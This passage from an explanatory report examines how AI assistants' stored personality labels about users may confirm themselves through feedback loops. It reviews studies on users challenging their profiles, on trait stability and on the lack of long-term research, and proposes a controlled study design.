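Shang and colleagues found that users challenged their profiles when they had the means to do so. Their software linked each rating to quotations from the worker's own conversations and showed it beside the worker's self-rating. Some workers spotted mistakes in the profile, while others revised their opinion of themselves after reading the evidence. These revisions are hard to interpret, because a worker who changes her self-rating to match the software may have learned something true or may have entered the acceptance loop, and the new rating would be the same in both cases. The researchers collected self-ratings before showing workers their profiles, which at least preserves an independent record.

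Traits are also fairly stable over several years, as the retest figures for the Big Five show, and jobs, families and friends influence people for many more hours than an assistant does. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people remained much more like their earlier selves than like each other after a nine-minute conversation. The average person's self-ratings changed by a total of 1.57 between the two questionnaires, counting changes in either direction, while two different people differed by 5.36.

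Stable personality traits protect better against the acceptance loop than against the other two loops. The accountant in the worked example has a perfectly stable personality, but the system still comes to assign 99% probability to the wrong label because a small change in her behaviour inside the app is enough to produce that result. Stable traits would help expose the mistake only if someone measured them outside the app.

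### The lack of long studies

No published study appears to have followed users of a deployed product for months to see whether its personality labels confirmed themselves. Most of the experiments above lasted less than an hour. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) ran longer, measuring people's opinions of a new chatbot four times, a week apart. At first, participants saw it much as they saw the AI companions they already had, but in the second week the two sets of ratings moved significantly further apart on 16 of 22 measures. The study did not track how the chatbot characterised participants, but its results are a reason not to assume that the effects of a first conversation will simply build up over time.

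Companies that store personality labels could do the research fairly cheaply, because they already have records of when each label first appeared, how often it changed and which answers it influenced. They would need to add a random group of users for whom the assistant ignores the label when answering. They would also need to give everyone a personality questionnaire at the start and again after six months or a year, and keep the results from the assistant.
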